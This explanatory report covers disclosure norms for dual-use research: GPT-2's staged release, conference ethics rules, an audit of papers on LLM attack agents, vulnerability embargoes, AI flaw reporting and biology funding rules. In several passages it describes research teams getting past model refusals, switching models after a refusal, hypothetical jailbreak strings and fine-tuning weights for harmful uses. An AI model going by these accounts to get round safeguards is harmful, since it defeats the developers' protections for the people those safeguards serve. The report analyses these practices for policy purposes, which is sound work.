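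Defences were not ready by then. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If 1,000 of a million posts on a website were machine-written, a detector that misclassified 5% of each kind of post would catch 950 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag almost 50,000 human ones.

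OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but this is little help in judging whether the delay was necessary. The danger may have been small, or the only version worth misusing may have been the one OpenAI was holding back. The Middlebury researchers had shown that further training could make GPT-2 generate white supremacist or jihadist propaganda, so misuse was at least possible. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Given such mixed evidence, the Disclosure Decision Matrix unsurprisingly gave no clear answer for GPT-2.

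OpenAI's decision not to release the full GPT-2 model divided researchers from the start. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that AI research can only progress sustainably if researchers consider how people might misuse their models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching group fast.ai, made the case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but declined to say what OpenAI should have done.

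Many complaints on social media were about credit and access. Some researchers objected that journalists had tried GPT-2 before scientists could. Others thought the warning was advertising, and one mocked the idea that a gain of 0.8 points on a standard language test had made the technology dangerous. Suspicion of advertising is a lasting difficulty for any norm that relies on laboratories to report their own risks, because a laboratory that calls its model unusually dangerous is also calling it unusually capable, and competitors will think it is boasting.

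### Why some laboratories followed and others did not

Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, studied the episode through 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021. Most were AI researchers at universities and companies. They were not a random sample, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in publication risks than their colleagues were.

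Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. It delayed when a malicious person could download a model like the largest GPT-2 by about four to seven months. Several companies withheld similar models. Hugging Face, which then made a chatbot, thought it unfair to release a large model before OpenAI did because it had borrowed so much from GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect. The chip maker Nvidia withheld the weights of an 8.3-billion-parameter model, according to an OpenAI employee, to avoid bad publicity.

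Other groups released their models anyway. On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet made a model of GPT-2's full size public, and two days later two graduate students at Brown University released one. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that was easier to steer towards a chosen style or subject. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of such models contributed to the decision to release the last version of GPT-2.

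Shevlane attributes the difference largely to how research is organised. Companies can review papers before publication and forbid employees to release models, and their lawyers and press officers worry about the consequences. Universities produce much of the field's work, but their departments have little such power. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations in 2020, and 54% of the papers had only academic authors. To get every group able to copy GPT-2 to wait, someone would have had to persuade many people who had no common employer and could all advance their careers by publishing.

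Companies that sold computing power also had a reason to help the copiers. Google gave the Brown students about $500,000 worth of free computing, though they thought most of it was wasted. One of them thought a patient person could train the model for less than $10,000. He saw Google's gift as marketing, because such models were then much easier to train on Google's chips than on Nvidia's. Nvidia withheld its own large model but published the code for training one on its hardware.

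The most avoidable cause was OpenAI's narrow arrangement for sharing the model with researchers. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI wanted to study how to detect machine-written news. Its lead author recalled that OpenAI offered only a smaller GPT-2, through a demonstration page that did not allow the experiments the team wanted to run. The team trained its own model, Grover, and emailed the largest version to researchers who asked for it, after little more than an internet search to check that they were real people. The Brown students had also tried and failed to get access to GPT-2 to study it. OpenAI's caution thus led some researchers to build new models, which they shared less carefully. A short application form, like the one for DuPont's mice, might have preserved the delay better than the four partnerships did.

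Persuasion can stop a release. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 model and would release it unless somebody changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy told him more about possible misuse but did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of superintelligent systems, then argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that the field needed to get used to respecting a colleague's request for caution before more dangerous systems arrived. Leahy agreed at once and kept the model private. His copy later proved much weaker than he had believed when he made the decision, so withholding it prevented little harm.

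OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. An employee told Shevlane that the company had thought of CLIP mainly as a tool for classifying images and had not expected people to combine it with other software to create pictures, as they did during the early stages. This is better evidence for staging than GPT-2 provides, because OpenAI could consider the new use before releasing larger versions.

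The method also requires good security. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. OpenAI had by then moved away from voluntary coordination for its main models. From 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through hosted access, and GPT-3 was much more expensive to copy than GPT-2, so OpenAI relied less on other laboratories to show restraint.

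### Support for review before publication

Researchers were less hostile to restrictions than the arguments over GPT-2 suggest. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed authors from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2 model. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 59% supported review before publication for work with some chance of causing harm.

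While 84% of respondents thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most of them could therefore accept a norm that kept the paper public but allowed exceptions for weights, which is roughly what OpenAI had done. The survey reached 3,030 people, of whom 524 (17%) answered at least part of it. If people who cared about the subject were more likely to reply, the true level of support was lower. It is also easier to agree that somebody should review risky work than to accept a decision to withhold one's own.

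The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, tried to turn this general support into advice. At a dinner it held with OpenAI in March 2019, guests could not agree on whether company reviews should check for malicious uses. The Partnership later drafted questions for researchers to ask themselves, such as why they might regret a publication a year later. Salesforce used these questions before releasing its model, and described the process in its paper as drawing on values from across society. But Shevlane found that the company had consulted only the Partnership's staff, who did not recommend release, and had kept its answers confidential.

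In May 2021 the Partnership published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which makes six recommendations:

- Researchers should disclose more information about their work and its possible effects.
- They should make discussion of those effects a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review the effects earlier in a project.
- They should commend staff who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should consider in peer review how well authors have dealt with the effects.
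- They should also have a separate process for reviewing risky papers.

All six cover noticing and discussing risk, but not when to withhold a model or who should still receive it.

### Impact statements at AI conferences

In 2019 NeurIPS accepted a paper on generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice, and critics asked why nobody had considered the possible harm. For 2020 the organisers required every paper to include a short broader impact statement on the work's likely effects on society. The idea came from Hecht and colleagues, who had complained in 2018 that computing papers described benefits to society and left out the risks. Reviewers could also refer a paper to ethics specialists.

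Authors mostly complied. Shevlane cites an audit by Ashurst and colleagues, which found that about 90% of papers in 2020 had a statement rather than a note that none was needed. The statements averaged seven sentences. In a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, some authors said the requirement made them think, while others called it a burden or compared it to writing fiction. Shevlane judged the statements generally poor. A researcher who worked on general training methods said that authors avoided anything a reviewer might dispute because they mainly wanted the paper accepted, and that they wrote about safe subjects such as carbon emissions because they had seen others do so.

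NeurIPS relaxed the rule in 2021. Authors no longer had to write a separate statement, but they had to report in a checklist whether they had discussed potential harms. By 2025 NeurIPS rejected any paper that lacked the checklist without reviewing it. One question covered safeguards for releasing data or models at high risk of misuse, though authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason. In 2025 ICML required an impact statement, but for papers with no unusual effects it supplied a standard sentence stating that nothing needed to be highlighted. The NeurIPS question is closer to proportional disclosure because it concerns what the authors did about a release.

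Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS rarely stopped a paper. In 2020 they examined 13 papers, and the conference rejected four on ethical grounds while accepting about 1,900 papers overall. In 2021 the conference had 105 ethics reviewers and rejected one paper on ethical grounds. It accepted eight others on condition that their authors made changes.

Shevlane read the reviews of 14 papers and found that the required changes were often to wording. One paper showed how to identify people from the way they play chess, and the method might also work on their writing. The team added a section arguing that chess was a harmless setting in which to study the danger, and NeurIPS accepted the paper. Another team had trained a vision system partly on brain scans of monkeys, and reviewers asked how the team had treated the animals. These requests were reasonable, but they did not change what either team released.

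Conferences are poorly placed to do more. The effect of a general method depends on later work by other people, which its authors cannot predict or control. Rejection is also a severe penalty, so organisers cannot use it often without losing the support of the field. Researchers tend to admire most the papers that most increase AI's capabilities. NeurIPS gave a Best Paper award to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which OpenAI had delayed because it feared speeding up the development of more capable systems. Rejecting the paper would not have kept the work secret, because authors commonly post their papers online before a conference decides.

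*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics statements change little unless somebody has the authority to refuse. It supports this with historical comparisons and a simple mathematical model, though the model's assumptions largely determine its result. The NeurIPS record suggests that authority is not enough on its own. From 2020, the organisers could reject papers on ethical grounds but had no agreed way of deciding which research was too dangerous to publish.

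### What security conferences required in 2026

Computer security conferences have an advantage here because many of their papers describe a specific tool or flaw that an attacker could use. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the 2026 rules of six of these conferences. In the table, "conditional" means that the conference encourages the item or requires it only in some cases, such as when authors find a new flaw.

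| What authors must provide | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | IEEE EuroS&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | ACM AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A titled ethics section | Required | Required | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| An analysis of who is affected | Required | No | No | Conditional | No | No |
| An analysis of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | No |
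| Measures to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| A discussion of misuse | Conditional | No | No | Conditional | No | No |
| Details of any ethics board review | Conditional | Conditional | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| Private reporting of flaws to those who can fix them | Conditional | Conditional | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |

All six conferences may reject papers that do not comply with their ethics rules. USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. It requires authors to weigh the harms to each affected group, explain why they decided to go ahead, and either describe how they reduced the risks or list the ones that remain. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS cover ethics in a sentence or two, so they could reject a paper for breaking a rule they have barely explained.

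None of the seven items specifically covers how openly authors released their code, or why. An author could discuss misuse thoroughly and still post a dangerous tool for anyone to download. USENIX Security comes closest to preventing this, but it also accepts a list of the risks that authors did not reduce.

### An audit of 54 papers on attack agents

Happe and Cito then examined how researchers had reported such risks in papers that introduced autonomous offensive agents, programs in which a language model selects and carries out attacks on a computer system. Companies can use these agents to test their own defences, but anyone who obtains one can use it to attack someone else's network.

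They found 35 papers by searching an index of mostly peer-reviewed work, and another 19 by following citations to two early papers in the field. All dated from 2023 to 2026. Happe coded each paper on 11 dimensions, based on the conference rules and the Menlo Report, a US government guide to ethics in computing research. Two language models also coded the papers as a check, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

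Nine of the dimensions have a scale from explicit treatment to none:

| Dimension | Explicit | Partial | Absent | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 20 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| People affected and their benefits | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | 4 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Recognition of dual use | 19 | 12 | 23 | 0 |
| Effect of better models in future | 2 | 7 | 45 | 0 |
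| Protection of the experiment | 18 | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| Ethics board review | 0 | 1 | 9 | 44 |
| Private reporting of new flaws | 1 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Advice for defenders | 4 | 13 | 37 | 0 |

The tenth dimension was the release of the agent itself. Twenty-one papers came with public code, and six more printed the instructions that direct the language model to attack, so half of the 54 released something an attacker could use. Only four cited security reasons for withholding the code or limiting access to it. The other 23 did not mention availability.

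The eleventh concerned the safeguards in language models. Nine teams got around a model's refusals and did not say whether they had told its developer. Three others chose a model that refused less. Someone who found a software flaw of similar importance would normally report it privately to the vendor, but researchers seem to regard getting past a refusal as an ordinary step in building an agent.

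Happe and Cito's main finding is that 31 papers (57%) acknowledged that their work could serve attackers, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete measure against misuse. Concrete measures were privately reporting a flaw or a bypassed safeguard, restricting access for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to language models. Including general security advice raises the share to 33%. Far more papers (91%) described some protection for the experiment, such as running the agent on an isolated network. This protects bystanders during the research, but not after someone else has the code.

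Authors who recognised the danger were no more likely to keep their tools private. Of the 27 papers that released code or instructions, 70% mentioned dual use, compared with 44% of the rest. The releasing papers were also more likely to give defenders at least general advice. Peer review made no clear difference to ethics reporting, since the papers from the index did no better than the mostly unreviewed ones found through citations.

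The 15% figure may exaggerate the problem. Some authors who did not mention their code may have kept it private because they feared misuse, but the audit counted this only if they said so. Happe and Cito also calculated a very generous upper limit by counting all unreleased code and all general advice as measures against misuse, and by treating authors who had protected their experiments as aware of the danger. On those assumptions, 70% of the papers included some measure and 96% showed awareness of the risk.

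Most of the agents also automated well-known attacks, and only one paper reported new flaws. Ordinary security measures may therefore be adequate against many of them, and the marginal risk of releasing the code may be low. The audit did not measure that risk, so it cannot show how many of the 27 releases were mistakes. It did find that only four papers explicitly weighed the harms against the benefits and explained why the authors had gone ahead.

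### What a test of the rules would need

Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, so they provide a baseline of what researchers did without such rules rather than evidence that the rules have failed. Happe and Cito predict that authors will discuss harm more under the rules but do little more to prevent it, because they can meet most of the requirements by writing a better ethics section. The experience of NeurIPS makes this plausible.

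To find out whether the rules work, researchers would have to code later papers in the same way, preferably without knowing each paper's conference or year. Simply comparing papers from before and after 2026 would be misleading, because stronger models might make authors more careful even if no conference had changed its rules. Comparing conferences would help, because if the rules work, reports of concrete measures should rise more at USENIX Security, which requires them, than at AsiaCCS, which does not.

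The sample would have to be much larger. A study would need about 120 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 30% at the usual significance level. Happe and Cito found 54 papers in more than three years. A study could reach the required number sooner by including other security research with a risk of misuse, such as tools for finding software flaws.

The published papers would not be enough, because a strict conference may drive authors elsewhere. Organisers would need to report how many papers they rejected or changed on ethical grounds, and someone would have to check whether the rejected ones appeared at another conference or online. Researchers should also look for the code and ask developers whether they received the reports that authors say they sent.

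The same study should measure the harm to open research. If more authors restrict their code, other scientists could request copies and record how many they receive, how long the copies take to arrive, and whether they can reproduce the results. A rule that reduced public releases but kept defenders from obtaining the tools would repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-2.

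## Software vulnerability disclosure: how a practice became a standard

OpenAI borrowed its label for the GPT-2 release from computer security, where people had long argued over what to do with a flaw in someone else's software. Most security researchers now practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish it after an agreed time. The practice began as a habit and is now partly law, and people complied for different reasons at each stage.

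### From open quarrel to fixed deadlines

In the early 1990s most people who found a flaw told the software's maker (the vendor) and waited. Vendors often did nothing, because a flaw customers hadn't heard of did them little harm. In 1993 frustrated researchers started a mailing list, Bugtraq, where they posted full details and sometimes working attack code. This "full disclosure" embarrassed vendors into acting, but criminals could read the list too. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft attacked the practice as "information anarchy".

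CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had adopted a compromise by then. From 2000 it normally published a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the vendor had a fix. It had no legal power over vendors, but they knew from the deadline when their customers would learn of a flaw.

Google's Project Zero, a team formed in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, made the deadline stricter in practice. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the date, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team now allows vendors 90 days, plus up to 14 more if a fix is about to ship. If a vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* cuts the 90 days to seven.

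By July 2025, vendors had met Google Project Zero's deadline for 95.5% of 2,131 flaws, and the team had published the other 95 without a fix. One vendor responded 40% faster than before. The team had extended its deadlines in only 10 cases, which probably helped convince vendors that it would enforce them. However, these are Google's own figures, and the team acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from vendors delaying work on other researchers' reports.

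### Standards and legal duties

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission then turned common practice into written procedures. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers a vendor's internal work of checking and fixing a reported flaw. ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories. Companies could ignore both without penalty, but the standards gained influence partly because governments could cite them. For example, a 2020 US law on connected devices required the federal standards agency to align its guidelines for handling flaws with the two standards.

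Also in 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to accept vulnerability reports from the public. Each agency had 180 days to publish a policy on which systems outsiders could test and where to send their findings. It also had to promise not to take legal action against people who tested in good faith. An agency could ask a reporter to wait a reasonable time before publishing, but could not demand permanent silence. Agencies complied because federal law made the order binding on them, and CISA reduced their work by opening a shared reporting service in 2021.

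The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act added fines. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72. It must submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy.

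In 2023, security experts objected to a draft of the Act because it would have told many government bodies about unfixed flaws. A spy agency could exploit that information, or a thief could steal it. The final text lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it on in some circumstances.

The law came more than 30 years after Bugtraq and mostly requires what careful vendors were already doing. Legislators who wanted a similar rule for AI research would have far fewer established practices to copy.

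### How long an embargo should last

CERT/CC set its embargo at 45 days and Google set its at 90. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models what should determine the length. In the model, a public-interest body such as CERT/CC sets the embargo, and the vendor then decides when to release a fix. Vendors normally take longer than is best for society because their customers suffer most of the harm. A shorter embargo hurries them, but one that ends before the fix is ready exposes users to attack.

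In an invented example, fixing a flaw within 60 days costs the vendor $600,000, and halving the time doubles the cost. While the flaw is secret, a few attackers find it on their own and do $10,000 of harm a day. Once it is public, the harm rises to $100,000 a day until the vendor fixes it. The vendor pays a tenth of the harm in compensation.

| Embargo | Day of the fix | Harm from attacks | Cost of the fix | Total |
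|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 190 | $1.9 million | $0.2 million | $2.1 million |
| 90 days | 90 | $0.9 million | $0.4 million | $1.3 million |
| 60 days | 60 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| 30 days | 60 | $3.3 million | $0.6 million | $3.9 million |
| None | 60 | $6.0 million | $0.6 million | $6.6 million |

Around day 60, another day of delay saves the vendor about $10,000 in development costs. While the flaw is secret, a day's delay adds only $1,000 in compensation, so the vendor keeps waiting. After publication, a day's delay adds $10,000, which cancels the saving. A 60-day embargo therefore makes the vendor finish on day 60. A 30-day embargo does not make it finish any sooner, so users are exposed from day 30 to day 60.

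Arora and colleagues also found that a longer embargo does not always produce a better fix. The best embargo is shorter when some users can protect themselves without a fix, for instance by switching off the faulty feature, because those users need to hear about the flaw early. Earlier disclosure may leave other users worse off.

The model assumes that a fix will eventually exist and that the vendor can make it. AI research often breaks both assumptions.

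### Does the analogy with AI hold?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) noticed that both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed arguments from computer security. One of the Brown University students who copied the model criticised OpenAI's delay of several months by pointing out that software flaws often stay private for only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe asked when such comparisons are valid.

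Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or learned it from each other, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. The attackers who gain most can apply a result but could not have discovered it themselves. Defenders gain if the knowledge is new to them, enough people work on the problem, and an effective fix can reach the people at risk at a reasonable cost.

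Software flaws do well on these criteria, and door locks do badly. Attackers can often find the same software flaw themselves, and a vendor can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

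Many misuses of AI resemble the lock problem because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that. A detector might help, but it could require a company to monitor calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does.

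That conclusion rests on reasoning and examples rather than measurement, and it leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of publication. The framework also makes a debatable choice by having researchers ignore the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same result and consider what they would want the whole field to do. This removes an excuse that every team could use at once, but a team that knows a competitor will publish next week gains almost nothing by waiting alone. Estimating marginal risk avoids part of the problem by accounting for what is already available, but researchers still have to decide how to treat results that are about to be published.

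Two hypothetical cases show how much the answer depends on how the model is released. In one, a tester finds a string of characters that makes a hosted chatbot ignore its safety training. In the other, a tester finds that a widely downloaded model, after a day of further training, can teach a novice to make a poison.

| Factor | Flaw in the hosted model | Capability in the downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
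| Would misusers learn of it anyway? | Quite likely, since many people try to defeat chatbots' safeguards | Experts might; a novice probably would not |
| Could they use it? | At once, by pasting in the string | Yes, once someone posts the altered model |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually a partial one: block the string, then retrain the model | None for copies that people already have |
| Can the fix spread? | Yes, the developer updates its servers and every user has the change | Only to people who choose to install a new version |

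An ordinary embargo works for the chatbot. The developer gets a few weeks to fix it, and the tester then publishes the method so that others can study it. Other developers should also get the details during the embargo, because the same string may work on their models.

A 90-day embargo would probably expire with the weights unchanged. The tester can still tell the authorities that control the ingredients and the developer, who can remove the hazardous material from the next model's training data. A public warning that left out the training method would let websites decide whether to keep hosting the model. But an embargo is most useful before anyone can download the weights, while the developer can still change them or give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

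### Reporting flaws in AI models

Even where the analogy is good, AI lacks many of the institutions and procedures that computer security has built. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed two protections for outsiders who test a company's models in good faith: a legal safe harbor, in which the company promises not to sue them, and a technical one, which protects their accounts from suspension. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the paper examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Some companies had suspended the accounts of researchers who reported flaws.

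A trial in the same year showed another difference from software. *To Err is AI (2024)* describes how members of the public reported flaws in OLMo, an unusually open language model. One response was to change the documentation to exclude legal advice from the model's intended uses. Many software customers would not accept this as a way to fix bugs. It may count as resolving a report about OLMo, since a flaw is partly a failure to do what the developer promised, but people could still ask the model for legal advice.

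In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research. An organisation that adopts it authorises good-faith testing and promises not to take legal action over it. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the framework also covers people who study safety and unexpected behaviour, even if they have not found a conventional security hole. Adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne explains that the promise binds only the organisation that makes it, so testers are still exposed to claims from anyone else.

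Testers also have trouble finding out where to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Three accepted anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only two included a question about whether the reporter had already gone public or was about to, though recipients considered this information essential for deciding which reports to handle first. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

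Their remedy, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form that sends one report to many recipients. It has six required questions, keeps no central copy of the report, and lets the reporter choose who receives it. CERT/CC, the security organisation MITRE and the model-hosting company Hugging Face helped connect it to their own systems. A single form makes an embargo across several developers more practical, but more people then know the embargoed information. Google Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports beyond the vendor because it has seen wider sharing cause leaks and slow fixes.

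FLARE-AI's designers tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports or faster repairs. They describe no deadline for developers to act, and they still call legal protection for testers essential. They believe AI flaw reporting is decades behind software flaw reporting. That lag may help explain why nine teams in Happe and Cito's audit of attack agents got around a model's refusals without saying whether they had told its developer.

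### AI-found bugs and the 90-day window

AI has also disrupted software vulnerability disclosure, the older practice that AI research was supposed to learn from, because models now find flaws much faster than people can fix them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97, according to figures quoted in Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and counted 629 with fixes (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while the people who maintain the projects fixed about three.

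Many of the November reports were too recent to judge, but those sent by 22 May were all more than five months old. Maintainers had fixed at most 39% of those earlier reports, even if all 629 fixes were for them. That is far below Project Zero's 95.5%, though the comparison is not fair because many of Project Zero's reports go to large companies with paid security staff. Anthropic also sends some findings without independent checks, and a maintainer may reasonably decide that a real bug is not worth fixing.

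Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. In February 2026, he ended its cash rewards for vulnerability reports after receiving many that described invented flaws. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how reports kept coming, but most were now technically sound. This did not reduce the work, because each report takes hours or days to assess, good ones take longer than bad ones, and several people often report the same bug after running the same tools. Once Stenberg's team confirms a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

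Secrecy also protects users less than it used to. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) reports that he saw attempts to exploit a flaw in a web library on his own server about ten minutes after publicly posting a fix. This may have been a coincidence, since automated scanners constantly try similar attacks on websites. His other test is more convincing. Told only roughly what kind of flaw to look for, his AI agent found related problems, and it built a working attack in under a minute. He used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable had refused to help him.

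An older experiment by Fang and colleagues (2024, cited in Madhavapeddy) supports the same conclusion. A GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given a description of each, and 7% without one. Stronger models presumably need less information to exploit a flaw.

*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that maintainers used to owe researchers a quick reply because the researchers offered scarce insight and kept it confidential. Now that maintainers and attackers can both get similar results from a model, Valsorda thinks embargoes matter much less and sorting real flaws from false ones matters more. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), written for the software company Red Hat, argues instead that AI's speed should not displace a process based on human trust. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's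 plan for AI-found flaws lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, which is closer to Fox's position.

Anthropic has kept the embargo but shortened it. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) replaces the company's 90-day window with 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic's reasons are that models can help to write fixes and that different people increasingly find the same bug. VulnCheck, a security company, found some independent support for the second reason. Several projects appear to have released fixes before Anthropic reported the flaws, though their maintainers may have found the bugs themselves.

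The two reasons are not equally strong in the earlier example. If attackers find the secret flaw so much more often that they do $40,000 of harm a day, a 30-day embargo still costs more than a 60-day one, $4.8 million against $3 million, because the vendor still needs 60 days. If AI also cuts the cost of fixing by three quarters, the vendor will finish by day 30, and the shorter embargo will cost less, $1.5 million against $2.1 million. The case for the new deadline therefore depends mainly on whether maintainers can work faster, and the record up to November is not encouraging. Anthropic says it will include a proposed fix where it can and agree a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. It will also allow more time for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

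A deadline also has to be believable. Anthropic acknowledges that some serious flaws passed its 90-day limit without being published, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. The extension was considerate to overworked volunteers, but Project Zero got results by almost never making exceptions.

Faster searching also makes early announcements riskier. Since 2025 Project Zero has announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). The team thinks a product's name is too vague to help attackers, but that was easier to defend when an expert needed weeks to search a large program. Anthropic withholds even the project's name until the embargo ends. Its public ledger first shows only a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash,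 but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the original entry.

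## Grant conditions and restricted papers in biology

Research funders can choose which projects to pay for and attach conditions to the money before the work starts, whereas a reporting deadline takes effect only after somebody has found a flaw. Biologists have much more experience with such conditions than AI researchers do, having argued since 2011 over studies that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The US government has rewritten its rules several times since then, and the latest version barely applies to AI models.

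### How a grant condition works

The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), issued on 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful in any of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. Agencies may fund work that could have such a result only after an independent review. For other projects on living things, researchers mainly have to confirm in writing that neither description applies.

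| Stage | What the researcher must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | State whether the project could fall under either description and, if so, analyse its risks and benefits | A university review group of at least five experts |
| Before the award | Submit a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk | A single federal review board, which should give its recommendation within 90 days |
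| During the project | Follow the plan, stop if the risk grows, and report within 24 hours if the work may have become prohibited | The university group, at least once a year |
| At publication | If the journal asks, describe the precautions and any limits on information that the funder required | The journal |

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The government may also treat one researcher's violation as the university's. Compliance affects whether the government pays, so a false statement can lead to a claim under the law against defrauding the government. The federal board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work raises no concern.

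The risk of losing its funding gives a university a strong reason to check its own staff. AI conferences could not create such a reason when they asked for impact statements. The risk also gives the university a reason to be too cautious, since stopping a harmless project harms it much less than losing its funding.

The plan for reducing risk can include limits on sharing information and a duty to warn journals before submitting a paper. This lets a funder and a researcher agree on how to handle dangerous details before any exist. It avoids a fight over a finished manuscript, but only works for dangers that somebody predicted. OpenAI did not foresee that people would use CLIP to make pictures, and biologists also get unexpected results, which the duty to stop and report is meant to cover.

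### US policy from 2012 to late 2026

The current rules replace four earlier documents.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Funding agencies had to look through their own projects for seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins |
| September 2014 | Universities had to set up groups to identify and oversee such work themselves |
| 2017 | Projects expected to create more dangerous pandemic pathogens needed a review by the funding department |
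| May 2024 | A single policy combined these systems and covered many more pathogens |
| May 2025 | An executive order suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days |
| July 2026 | The new policy prohibited that research and replaced the list of pathogens with a general test of risk |

The 2012 policy already covered publication. If an agency could not reduce a project's risk in any other way, it could classify the work, stop funding it, or ask the researchers to voluntarily leave details out of their papers.

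The 2024 policy had little chance to work. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued its instructions for the policy in January 2025. The policy took effect on 6 May, one day after President Trump signed the order to replace it. The replacement was more than ten months late.

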